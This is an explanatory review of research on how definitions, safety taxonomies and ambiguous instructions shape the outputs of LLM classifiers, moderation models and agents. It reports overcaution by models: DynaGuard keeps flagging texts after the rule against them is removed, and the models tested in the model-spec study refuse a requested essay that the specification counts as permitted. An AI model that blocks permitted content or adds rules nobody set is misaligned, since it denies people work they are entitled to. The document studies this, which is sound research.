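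Fox News is an outlier, and its range includes moderating news comments by a definition written for game chat, which few people would choose to do.

Averaged over datasets, scores range from 76.4% to 82.6% across definitions and from 76.8% to 82.3% across models, about 6 points in each case. The range across definitions is probably inflated, because the highest average, for the Fox News definition, leaves out the Fox News comments, and the lowest, for CONDA's, includes them. On the four datasets that both averages cover, the Fox News definition scored about 81.8% and CONDA's about 80.4%.

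These averages hide some of the effect of definitions, because a narrow definition can help on one dataset and hurt on another. The choice of definition can therefore matter a lot for a particular project, but the study doesn't show that it matters more than the choice of model. That comparison would also require the range between models within each dataset.

On one dataset, however, Melis and colleagues found that the choice of model affected scores more than the definition did. The dataset contains hateful posts that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. With the dataset's own definition, Llama-3-8B scored 73.9 and Mistral-7B 53.8, a gap of 20 points. Across all definitions, Llama's scores varied by 2.5 points and Mistral's by 9.2. On their collection of real social media posts, the gap between models was much smaller, and the definition mattered about as much as the model.

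### What the choice of labels does to research findings

A few points of accuracy can matter because researchers usually label texts to compare groups, and the definition can reverse the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forums have 1,000 comments each. Forum A has 50 attacks on people's identity and 50 ordinary insults, while forum B has 20 and 130. A model with a narrow definition that counts only identity attacks would label 5% of the comments in A and 2% in B as toxic. With a broad definition that also counts insults, it would label 10% in A and 15% in B. The definition therefore changes which forum looks worse, even if the model never makes a mistake.

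In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions change when a model replaces human annotators on the same task. *LLM hacking* is their term for any wrong conclusion that results from choices such as the model or the prompt, whether or not the researcher intended it. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

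For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on a model's labels. The model's conclusion counted as wrong if it found a difference that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or got its direction wrong. They combined these errors as follows:

risk = (false findings + missed differences + wrong directions) / 2

The rate of false findings is calculated over the hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates over those with one. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. By this formula, a method that reported no difference half the time and otherwise picked a direction at random would have a risk of 62.5%, so the smallest models were not much better than guessing. Errors were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where a few changed labels can move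 it to the other side.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get one by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and at least one reversed the difference for 68.3% of those with a real one. Such high figures are possible because 18 models and five prompts give 90 combinations to choose from. If each independently had a 5% chance of a false finding, at least one would produce it 99% of the time.

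The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for, while the task explained 21% and the model's accuracy 8%. This is consistent with the large shifts that Casanova and colleagues found, because all the prompts Baumann and colleagues used for a task were meant to ask for the same labels, and many were paraphrases of one another. None replaced the definition with one from another project. The low figure is therefore evidence about prompt sensitivity, not evidence that a researcher can be careless about the definition.

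A small set of human labels, used alone, gave the best protection against false findings. With 100 human labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correction. However, small samples miss many real differences. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but they could raise the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 points.

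Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and removed texts on which annotators disagreed. That probably understates the risk for a label such as "toxic", on which people often disagree. As with the protest codebooks, human labels don't protect a study from an error of definition, because the annotators may use the same definition as the model rather than the researcher's.

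## Safety categories trained on one taxonomy and tested on another

A *moderation model* reads the messages going into or out of a chatbot and decides whether they break a rule. Developers can train it on a fixed list of categories, such as violence, self-harm and hate, but then they have to retrain it whenever the list changes. They can instead train it to read its categories from the prompt, where the user writes them as a policy and can edit them at any time.

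A fixed list of harms rarely covers everything that matters to a business. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Standard lists don't include unauthorised refunds. A fixed list can also forbid too much, for example when a medical chatbot needs to block sexual content but still discuss anatomy.

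General-purpose models change what they flag when a user's written policy replaces one definition of "toxic" with another. A moderation model may keep applying its original categories, because its developers have usually trained it on thousands of texts labelled under one taxonomy.

### Llama Guard on other developers' benchmarks

Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early model that takes its categories from the prompt. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses. Each training prompt contained a list of categories with descriptions, followed by a conversation. The model had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, give the numbers of the violated categories.

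To make the model use the list of categories, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the ones that a message violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A request for help with a burglary, for instance, would count as safe if the list didn't include crime.

They then tested Llama Guard on two benchmarks that use other taxonomies, putting each benchmark's categories in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model scores higher when it ranks unsafe texts above safe ones.

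| | Llama Guard's own test | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard scored 0.098 lower on OpenAI's dataset than on its own test, while OpenAI's service scored 0.092 higher on OpenAI's dataset than on Llama Guard's test. Each did better on the benchmark that resembled its training. But the benchmarks differ in their texts as well as their categories, and this kind of score also depends on how common unsafe texts are, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the categories.

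A second comparison used the same OpenAI texts and changed only the prompt. Llama Guard scored nearly as well with its own categories in the prompt (0.837) as with OpenAI's (0.847). Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872.

This result is less surprising because the model only had to judge whether a text was unsafe, and instructions for building a bomb, for example, are unsafe under almost any taxonomy. Scores were lower when the model had to identify the right category, partly because Llama Guard's own categories don't separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

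A system can also fail because its taxonomy has no matching category. None of the eleven categories in OpenAI's service was about weapons, and the service scored 0.035 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, while Llama Guard scored 0.798.

### Two taxonomies for Shieldstral

A harder test would use new categories and ask the model to tell them apart. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, built one for their moderation model, which has 3 billion parameters. Shieldstral reads a text and a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and gives a score based on how strongly it favours "yes" over "no":

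score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. Anything above 0.5 counts as a yes.

Shieldstral's training data came mostly from public safety datasets, but 4.4 million examples were generated from a taxonomy with 73 lowest-level categories in 11 broad classes. For the evaluation, Calvi and colleagues designed a separate taxonomy with 52 lowest-level categories in 12 broad classes.

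| Subject | Training taxonomy | Evaluation taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 15 categories in five groups | 4 categories in two groups |
| Weapons | "Guns and Illegal Weapons", "Indiscriminate Weapons" | "Conventional Weapons", "WMDs" |
| Sexual content | 3 categories, divided by explicitness | 4 categories, divided by consent |
| Crime | 13 categories in one broad class | 12 categories in three broad classes |
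| Privacy | 2 categories | 4 categories, including doxxing and trade secrets |

The four hate categories in the evaluation are hate speech, discrimination, bullying and personal attacks. According to Calvi and colleagues, no lowest-level category in one taxonomy matches a single category in the other.

If the training and test taxonomies were the same, Shieldstral could score well by memorizing which kinds of text belong to each training category. Because the category boundaries differ, memorization gives the wrong answer for any text that the two taxonomies classify differently.

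The evaluation also checks that a model doesn't answer yes to every harmful text. It pairs each question with one text that fits the category and one that fits a neighbouring category. For the question about physical violence, the second text describes a kidnapping, so the labelled answer is no. But kidnapping usually involves force, so a careful reader could reasonably answer yes. Language models wrote the texts and checked the labels, so some of the labels may be debatable.

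Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% on this evaluation, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a much larger OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On external text benchmarks, both averaged 84.9%. Other researchers wrote those benchmarks, which is an advantage. But Shieldstral was trained on a wide range of public safety datasets, so the benchmarks' categories were probably closer to those in its training data, even though Calvi and colleagues kept the test texts out of that data.

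The new taxonomy also overlaps with the training taxonomy more than the counts suggest. Calvi and colleagues say that 10 of its 12 broad classes have a counterpart in training, but their own alignment of the two taxonomies includes all 12. Both taxonomies use the name "Hate Speech". The evaluation therefore tests new boundaries within familiar subjects, and provides little evidence about policies on other subjects, such as refunds.

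How broad a category is can also affect a model's score. On the evaluation, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 90.1% on hate speech and 94.5% on discrimination, but only 65.0% on "group attacks", the category that contains both. Shieldstral scored between 90.8% and 94.6% on all three. The name may be part of the problem, since "group attack" could also mean an attack by a group, but Calvi and colleagues didn't test this.

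### What the extra training data changed

Calvi and colleagues also used a validation set with the evaluation taxonomy to measure how each stage of training affected performance. The base model never answered yes and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer must have been yes for the other 62.2%, which is also the score a model would get by always saying yes. We can use this split to estimate how often each version wrongly flagged a text from a neighbouring category.

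| Version | Violations found | Neighbouring texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers yes | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Trained on public data | 46.0% | under 10% | 61.1% |
| With generated data added | 95.0% | about 50% | 84.4% |
| Final merged model | 85.7% | about 13% | 88.7% |

Calvi and colleagues treat the 61.1% as evidence that public data alone lets the model generalise to unseen policies. Always answering yes would have scored higher, because the model said yes too rarely. But the model could distinguish the categories, since it flagged a far larger share of the matching texts than of the others.

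Adding the generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points, mostly because the model flagged texts much more readily. It also wrongly flagged about half of the neighbouring texts. The best balance came from *merging*, which combines the weights of several models into one, in this case both trained versions and a general instruction-following model.

The generated training data may also have helped because the same language models wrote the validation texts, probably in a similar style. Calvi and colleagues used different language models for the final evaluation, and Shieldstral still scored 91.3%, so familiarity with the style can't explain all of its success.

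### Changing only the policy

The evaluation of Shieldstral uses the same question with different texts, but to find out whether a model follows a policy, researchers need to change the question while keeping the text the same.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from a written policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model judged every text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the two models they were built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

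These scores require a model to be right under every policy at once, so they can look low even if it is usually right under each one. With five policies and an independent 85% chance of being right on each, a model would score 0.85⁵ = 44%. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used or how often the correct labels differed between them. If the labels rarely differed, a model could score well while giving the same verdict under every policy.

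OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle risks, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. The technical report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

Hoover and colleagues moved further from the usual safety categories with DynaBench, a dataset that includes rules such as "Do not give discounts". Its 543 test conversations use rules that don't appear in the training data. The table compares F1 scores on DynaBench with averages over six ordinary safety benchmarks.

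| Model | Safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |

LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard did very badly on DynaBench, but more than the rules had changed. Conversations could run to 13 turns and policies to 91 rules, and some rules required counting. LlamaGuard3 also received the whole policy as one custom category called "Policy Violations", unlike the categories it was trained on.

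Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% on DynaBench before any moderation training, 33.3% after training on ordinary safety datasets, and 75.4% after training on DynaBench's own training set. Learning fixed safety categories therefore helped little with unfamiliar written rules. DynaBench training carried over better to fixed categories, raising the model's score on WildGuard's safety test from 41.0% to 68.0%.

None of this shows that DynaGuard checks which rules are in the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this directly by deleting only the rules that an unsafe text violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict for the same text.

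| Model | F1 with the full policy | Unsafe texts that switched to "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

DynaGuard, the only one of the three models trained specifically to read policies, was the most likely to keep flagging content after Li and colleagues removed the rule against it. It did use the policy in some way, because when they removed the whole list of rules, all three models called nearly everything safe. Perhaps DynaGuard treats any list of rules as a sign that something is forbidden, and then flags whatever looks like misconduct.

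The model's training data may have encouraged this. Hoover and colleagues generated each DynaBench conversation for a particular policy. If the model rarely saw the same conversation with a different policy, it could learn to recognize typical violations without checking the rules. Inan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 by deleting violated categories from prompts during training.

The switch rates may include texts that a model had already called safe. If so, a model that rarely flags anything would get a high rate even if it ignored the policy, which could inflate Qwen3-4B's rate. This matters less when comparing DynaGuard with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, since the two had similar F1 scores. In some cases, another rule on the list might also have forbidden the text, so "unsafe" would still have been right. Li and colleagues also propose a competing model, so an independent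 replication would be useful.

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, and its verdict changed on about 13% of texts. For Qwen3-4B, the share was 20% without reasoning and 11% with it. These shares are similar to the 21% of predictions that changed when He and colleagues reversed a political codebook. Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations as a sign of instability, but these add no information beyond the averages. Each text counts as either consistent or not, so an average of 79.6% gives a standard deviation of 40.3 points.

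### Hiding label names during training

Like safety categories, labels in *information extraction* (finding and labelling pieces of text such as people's names) can change meaning from one dataset to another. For example, one well-known dataset labels pronouns such as "she" as PERSON, and another doesn't. Researchers have tried to make models rely on the definitions by hiding the label names.

In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) trained a model on annotation guidelines, which serve the same purpose as a codebook. Each prompt listed the labels with their definitions and a few examples. During training, they replaced label names such as PERSON with placeholders such as LABEL_1, as in the generic-label test for political codebooks. They also shuffled the labels, deleted some and reworded the definitions.

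The training texts came mostly from news and biomedicine. Sainz and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on other subjects, including films, music, politics and cybercrime. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 55.3%, compared with 42.3% for a similar model trained with label names but no guidelines. On the datasets used in training, the two were almost equal, at 73.0% and 73.3%. The guidelines therefore helped when the labels changed, but added little when the model could learn what the labels meant from training examples.

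Some labels were new and others had appeared in training, sometimes with a different definition. Both models did slightly worse on the new labels, but the gap was smaller for the model with guidelines. Results for individual labels varied widely.

| Label | Meaning in the guidelines | Names only | With guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAILER | A short promotional video for a film | 0.0% | 76.4% |
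| MEDIA | Titles of films, books and songs, but also fictional characters and languages | 13.6% | 69.1% |
| WRITER | Someone who creates literary works | 4.2% | 65.1% |
| POLITICAL PARTY | An organisation that competes in elections | 11.2% | 34.9% |
| SCIENTIST | Someone who studies or is expert in a natural science | 2.1% | 5.8% |

The guidelines helped most with label names like "trailer" and "media", which have several ordinary meanings. They helped much less with scientists, whom the model kept labelling as PERSON even though the science dataset uses that label only for people who are not scientists. Scientists are people in ordinary English, and the training data had used PERSON in roughly that sense. But the model handled the same division between WRITER and PERSON much better, so a label's familiar meaning doesn't always override the guidelines.

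The model also tended to label political parties as ORGANIZATION, as its training datasets had done. Here the requested label was new, and the error arose because an older label also fit.

Replacing the names with placeholders may have contributed little to the overall improvement. Training without this step lowered the average only from 55.3% to 54.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out the examples in the guidelines lowered it to 49.9%. Sainz and colleagues removed one feature at a time, however, so the other features may have compensated when the names were visible.

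A low score can also mean the test is wrong. Under one dataset's guidelines, years count as TIME, but its annotators didn't label them. The model followed the guidelines and scored 3.5% on that label.

### Separating boundaries, texts and names

Suppose a moderation model scores 90% on the benchmark it was trained for and 70% on another. The new categories may have different boundaries, or the new texts may be harder. A category may also have kept a familiar name while its meaning changed, as PERSON did. A researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

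cost of new boundaries = score(old texts, old categories) − score(old texts, new categories)

cost of new texts = score(old texts, new categories) − score(new texts, new categories)

cost of familiar names = score(new texts, new categories, neutral names) − score(new texts, new categories, usual names)

In an invented example, a model scores 90% on the old texts under the old categories, 84% on the old texts under the new categories, and 70% on the new texts under the new categories. Of the 20-point drop, 6 points come from the new boundaries and 14 from the new texts. If neutral names raise the final score from 70% to 73%, familiar names account for 3 of the 20 points. This difference can be negative if the familiar names help with most categories and hurt with only a few, so it is worth calculating for each category separately.

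The middle score, on the old texts under the new categories, is usually missing because someone would have to relabel those texts. Li and colleagues avoided this work by deleting rules, which automatically changes the correct verdict on a text if no other rule applies to it. Their method can test whether a model stops applying a deleted rule, but not whether it can apply a new one.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general solution. Annotators record which guidelines fit each text, such as "derogates women by comparing them to non-human entities", and a fixed table converts those guidelines into labels. The same record could become "sexist" in one taxonomy and "hate" in another, so researchers could change the categories without paying for new annotations. This works only for taxonomies built from the same guidelines. If a new policy makes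 a distinction that the guidelines don't, annotators would have to read the texts again.

Changing the texts can affect scores greatly even when the task stays much the same. When Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on multilingual benchmarks, it scored 91.4% on English prompts but 55.5% on Indonesian ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the scores were 87.7% and 78.5%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two benchmarks they combined cover different sets of languages. Still, a user who saw only Shieldstral's Indonesian score might wrongly blame the policy.

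The effect of names remains the least tested in moderation, where none of the experiments above included a generic-label test. A simple version would ask a model about each text twice, once using the term "hate speech" and once using only the policy's description of it. If the answers differed mainly on texts where the policy departs from the ordinary meaning of "hate speech", the name would be the likely cause.

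## Instructions and principles that allow more than one reading

A codebook or a safety policy at least gives a model a definition to follow. Other prompts could describe either of two tasks, so the model has to guess which one the user meant or ask.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this kind called AmbiBench. Each prompt contains an instruction, two labelled sentences and a third sentence to label. In this item, the reader sees only the first and last columns.

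| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hawk is in the canyon. | Animal | Outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum. | Human | Indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | Human | Outdoors | ? |

The first two sentences fit two rules, one in which X stands for animals and one in which X stands for outdoor places. The hiker is a human outdoors, so the first rule gives Y and the second gives X. In the clear version of the prompt, the instruction is "Output X if the sentence contains an outdoor location and Y otherwise", so the answer is X. In the unclear version, the words "category withheld" replace the location, and even a careful reader can only guess.

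AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs like this one. Of the other two pairs, one contrasts a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, and the other contrasts a proper name with a negation such as "may not be".

### People and the models of 2022

With the clear instruction, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models with further training on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did much worse, including the largest GPT-3 model without that training and smaller models with it. Neither size nor training on feedback was enough alone.

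When they weren't told the category, people and many models scored about 50%, which is chance. But people scored 100% on negation, though that figure is rough because fewer than ten people did each task. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. Noticing negation helps only when the user has negation in mind. Without the category, the negation items and the proper-name items look the same, so anyone who always goes by negation should get every proper-name item wrong.

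More examples can also settle which task the user means. In a second test, the category stayed hidden while the number of labelled sentences grew to 20. The two features varied at random, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of separating the two tasks. It does so when one feature matches the first sentence and the other doesn't. After n labelled sentences, the chance that both tasks still fit is

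p(both still fit) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the task is still ambiguous is one in eight after four sentences and about one in 500,000 after 20. An ideal learner would therefore almost always know the task after six or seven sentences. No model or person did that well, but text-davinci-002 was significantly more accurate than the 96 human participants. People may have tired over 20 sentences, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model superhuman.

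A model could do the task without being able to name it. When asked after 20 examples what the withheld category was, the two best models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper names, but struggled with the other four categories. Users therefore can't rely on asking a model how it has understood a task, at least with models of that generation.

Tamkin and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, which improved it enough to match text-davinci-002 on the remaining two. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference, so the model must have learned something about choosing between features and not just the format.

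The same problem can arise by accident in ordinary work. In another of their tests, a user asks for commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples use Japanese names and put the storage in Japan, so it is unclear whether storage for Margaret Richards should also go there or to a location that matches her name. Text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the location and sometimes changed it, with changes much more common for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem. But in a long command, a user might not notice that the location had changed.

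### Sentiment or topic

In AmbiBench, the two possible tasks are equally valid. With real text, a model may be strongly biased towards one rule before the user indicates which one they want. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 reviews labelled 1 or 0. Every review labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labelled 0 was a negative Yelp review, mostly of restaurants, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or subject. The researchers then tested the models on reviews where these two rules give different labels, such as praise for a steak.

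Text-davinci-002 used sentiment 92.4% of the time and topic 7.6%. Si and colleagues tried to change this by adding an instruction, using meaningful label words (such as "movie" instead of 1), and replacing half of the examples with ones that fit only the intended rule. They repeated the test with other rules in place of topic. The table shows how often the model followed the intended rule.

| Intended rule | No hint | Instruction | Label words | Clearer examples |
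| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film or Yelp review | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Short or long | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 23.9% |
| Any word in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Final exclamation mark or full stop | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Any of the three hints was enough to switch the model from sentiment to topic. None was enough to switch it to punctuation, even though the instruction specified which mark meant 1 and which meant 0. The model may have been too strongly biased toward sentiment, or it may have been bad at detecting punctuation and fallen back on sentiment. The test can't separate these explanations because the two rules gave different answers for every test review. The label words also varied in quality. "Short" and "long" describe length well, but the label for an exclamation mark was just "other".

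Models had to learn to follow the instruction. The original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, sorted by topic 43.9% of the time without a hint. This fell to 22.4% with the instruction to sort by source and rose to 99.0% with the label words.

Toxicity was not a strong default for text-davinci-002. When comments differed in toxicity and in another feature, such as length or the group they mentioned, and the prompt labeled them only 1 or 0 without mentioning toxicity, the model classified them by toxicity 45.9% of the time. An instruction that defined toxicity raised this to 60.1%. Instructions to use the other feature had a larger effect, raising its use from 54.1% to 77.0%.

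These models are obsolete, and a current one could probably easily check for an exclamation mark. Both studies also scored only labels, so a model couldn't get credit for asking which rule the user meant.

### Asking or silently choosing

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask for clarification. Of their 1,000 factual questions, 575 had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the question, they almost always answered, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

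The title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of them did worse on clear questions, labelling many of those ambiguous too. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would catch all 575 ambiguous ones, so the 60–80% partly reflects a tendency to use that label. The scoring also treated a reply that names one actress the same as a reply that names all three with their dates. For a question about Annie, the second reply is probably more helpful than asking the user which version they want. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

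Listing the possible answers doesn't work when the user wants a single action, or when essential information is missing. *LHAW* (2026) separates requests with several valid readings from requests that nobody can complete without more information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as file editors. Each ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply an agent's context and run its tools.

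The 48 tasks each had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. A request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary, for example. Compared with the complete versions:

- Unclear or missing goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points.
- Unclear or missing context added about 66,600 tokens per run without improving success.
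- Unclear or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points.

Some of the uncompleted tasks were sensible decisions to stop and ask, since the test never replied to a question. To estimate what a reply would have been worth, Huang and colleagues looked at how the same agent did on the complete version:

estimated gain = share of runs with a question × (success with complete information − actual success in those runs)

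Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks a question in 40% of runs. Without a reply, it succeeds in 5% of those runs, but with complete information it would have succeeded in 65%. Replies that gave it this information would then raise its overall success rate by 0.40 × 60 = 24 percentage points. If it asked in only 2% of runs, the gain would be 1.2 points.

By this estimate, replies would help agents finish many of the tasks they had left incomplete, but most constraint violations would remain. That makes sense because an agent without a goal gets stuck, while one that hasn't been told about a restriction can finish the job without noticing the omission. The scoring applied restrictions that some prompts had left out, so agents could break rules they had no way of knowing. The 73-point drop therefore doesn't only reflect failures to understand.

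How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models. The same model may therefore ask more questions in one product than in another, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

Other tests make asking a more obvious choice. The prompt in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tells a model either to write code or to ask one question. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents including GPT-6 Astra finish asking questions before their software is evaluated. A high rate of questions in such tests would be a poor guide to how often the same models ask unprompted. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does and filters out the rest. With each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, this method had the highest F1 score of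 those compared on ClarifyCodeBench.

### A light switch with two tasks

Sometimes a model can't find the right reading of an instruction, however well it understands language, because the same wording is used for different tasks. Yelamanchi (2026), in *Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions*, tested how well simple text-matching programs could match 296 written descriptions to 62 robot tasks. The description "Press the light switch" appears under both lamp_on and lamp_off. Its wording doesn't favour either label, so marking one of them wrong would penalise a reader for an unlucky guess.

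Yelamanchi left the phrase out of the main score. The choice hardly mattered here, since the best program scored 60.9% when only one label counted and 61.0% when either did, but it would matter in a test with many such phrases. A robot that could see the lamp would also have an advantage over any reader of the text, because it could tell whether pressing the switch would turn the lamp on or off. It might not need to decide, since it makes the same movement in both cases.

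One of the programs also wrongly matched a clear instruction, "plug the charger into the mains", to the task of unplugging a charger. So when two readers disagree, the text may be ambiguous or one of them may be wrong, and their answers alone don't show which.

### Principles that pull in different directions

The same difficulty arises with *model specifications*, or constitutions, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Developers use them in training, so an unclear passage could affect a model's behaviour in many conversations. To find such passages, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for requests on which models disagree (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025).

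The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, three models then wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, plus versions that leaned towards one or the other. This produced over 410,000 requests. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

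Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues scored each reply from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour), using a scale that Claude 4 Opus wrote for that request. Their measure of disagreement is

disagreement = the larger of the two values' standard deviations across models

A standard deviation of 1.5 or more counted as high. It is exactly 1.5 if six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2.

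Of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 (73%), and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 (23%). The two models could come from the same company, so these figures don't measure how often developers differ. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 on which OpenAI's five models strongly disagreed. They also wrote the requests to provoke disagreement, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

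They then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged every reply. A reply passed if most judges found it compliant. The middle row follows from the other two.

| Replies of the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests that divided these models |
| --- | --- | --- |
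| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame three kinds of flaw in the specification's text, including conflicts between principles and reliance on contested words. The specification tells models to assume good intentions but also to avoid harm, so when a request has both a dangerous use and a legitimate research use, either helping or refusing can violate a principle. It also tells models to "assume an objective point of view", but it isn't obvious what an objective view of fair pricing would be. Two models took opposite sides on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and both replies broke this rule.

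The third flaw is a lack of detail in the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models suggested safer means of self-protection, while others offered no alternative, but the judges had no basis in the specification for preferring the helpful refusals.

### Unclear text or different training

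The best sign of a conflict in the principles is a request on which all five models fail, because five different replies have all broken some rule. But this happened on only 5.1% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models. On 77.0%, some models passed and others failed, so the judges found at least one reply compliant with the specification. In those cases, training may have taught the principle to some models better than to others. Where all five passed despite disagreeing, OpenAI may have left the choice open on purpose.

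Agreement between models doesn't prove that a principle is clear either, because models with similar training can interpret an ambiguous text the same way. All five models, for example, refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, since the specification also tells models to present views from across the range of opinion.

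The judges provide more direct evidence about the text, since their task was to read and apply it. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 replies, with an average of 72%. They flagged about 40% of replies overall, so judges who flagged that share at random would agree 52% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

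The models that judged whether replies complied with the specification agreed moderately with each other. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. O3 judged the reply compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories broke the rule on accuracy. The specification apparently doesn't make clear whether an omission can count as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

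The judges are language models with their own training, though, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of replies while o3 flagged 35.5%. The count of apparent conflicts also depends on how the judges' votes are combined. In the most divisive requests, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Having people read the same passages would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the text.

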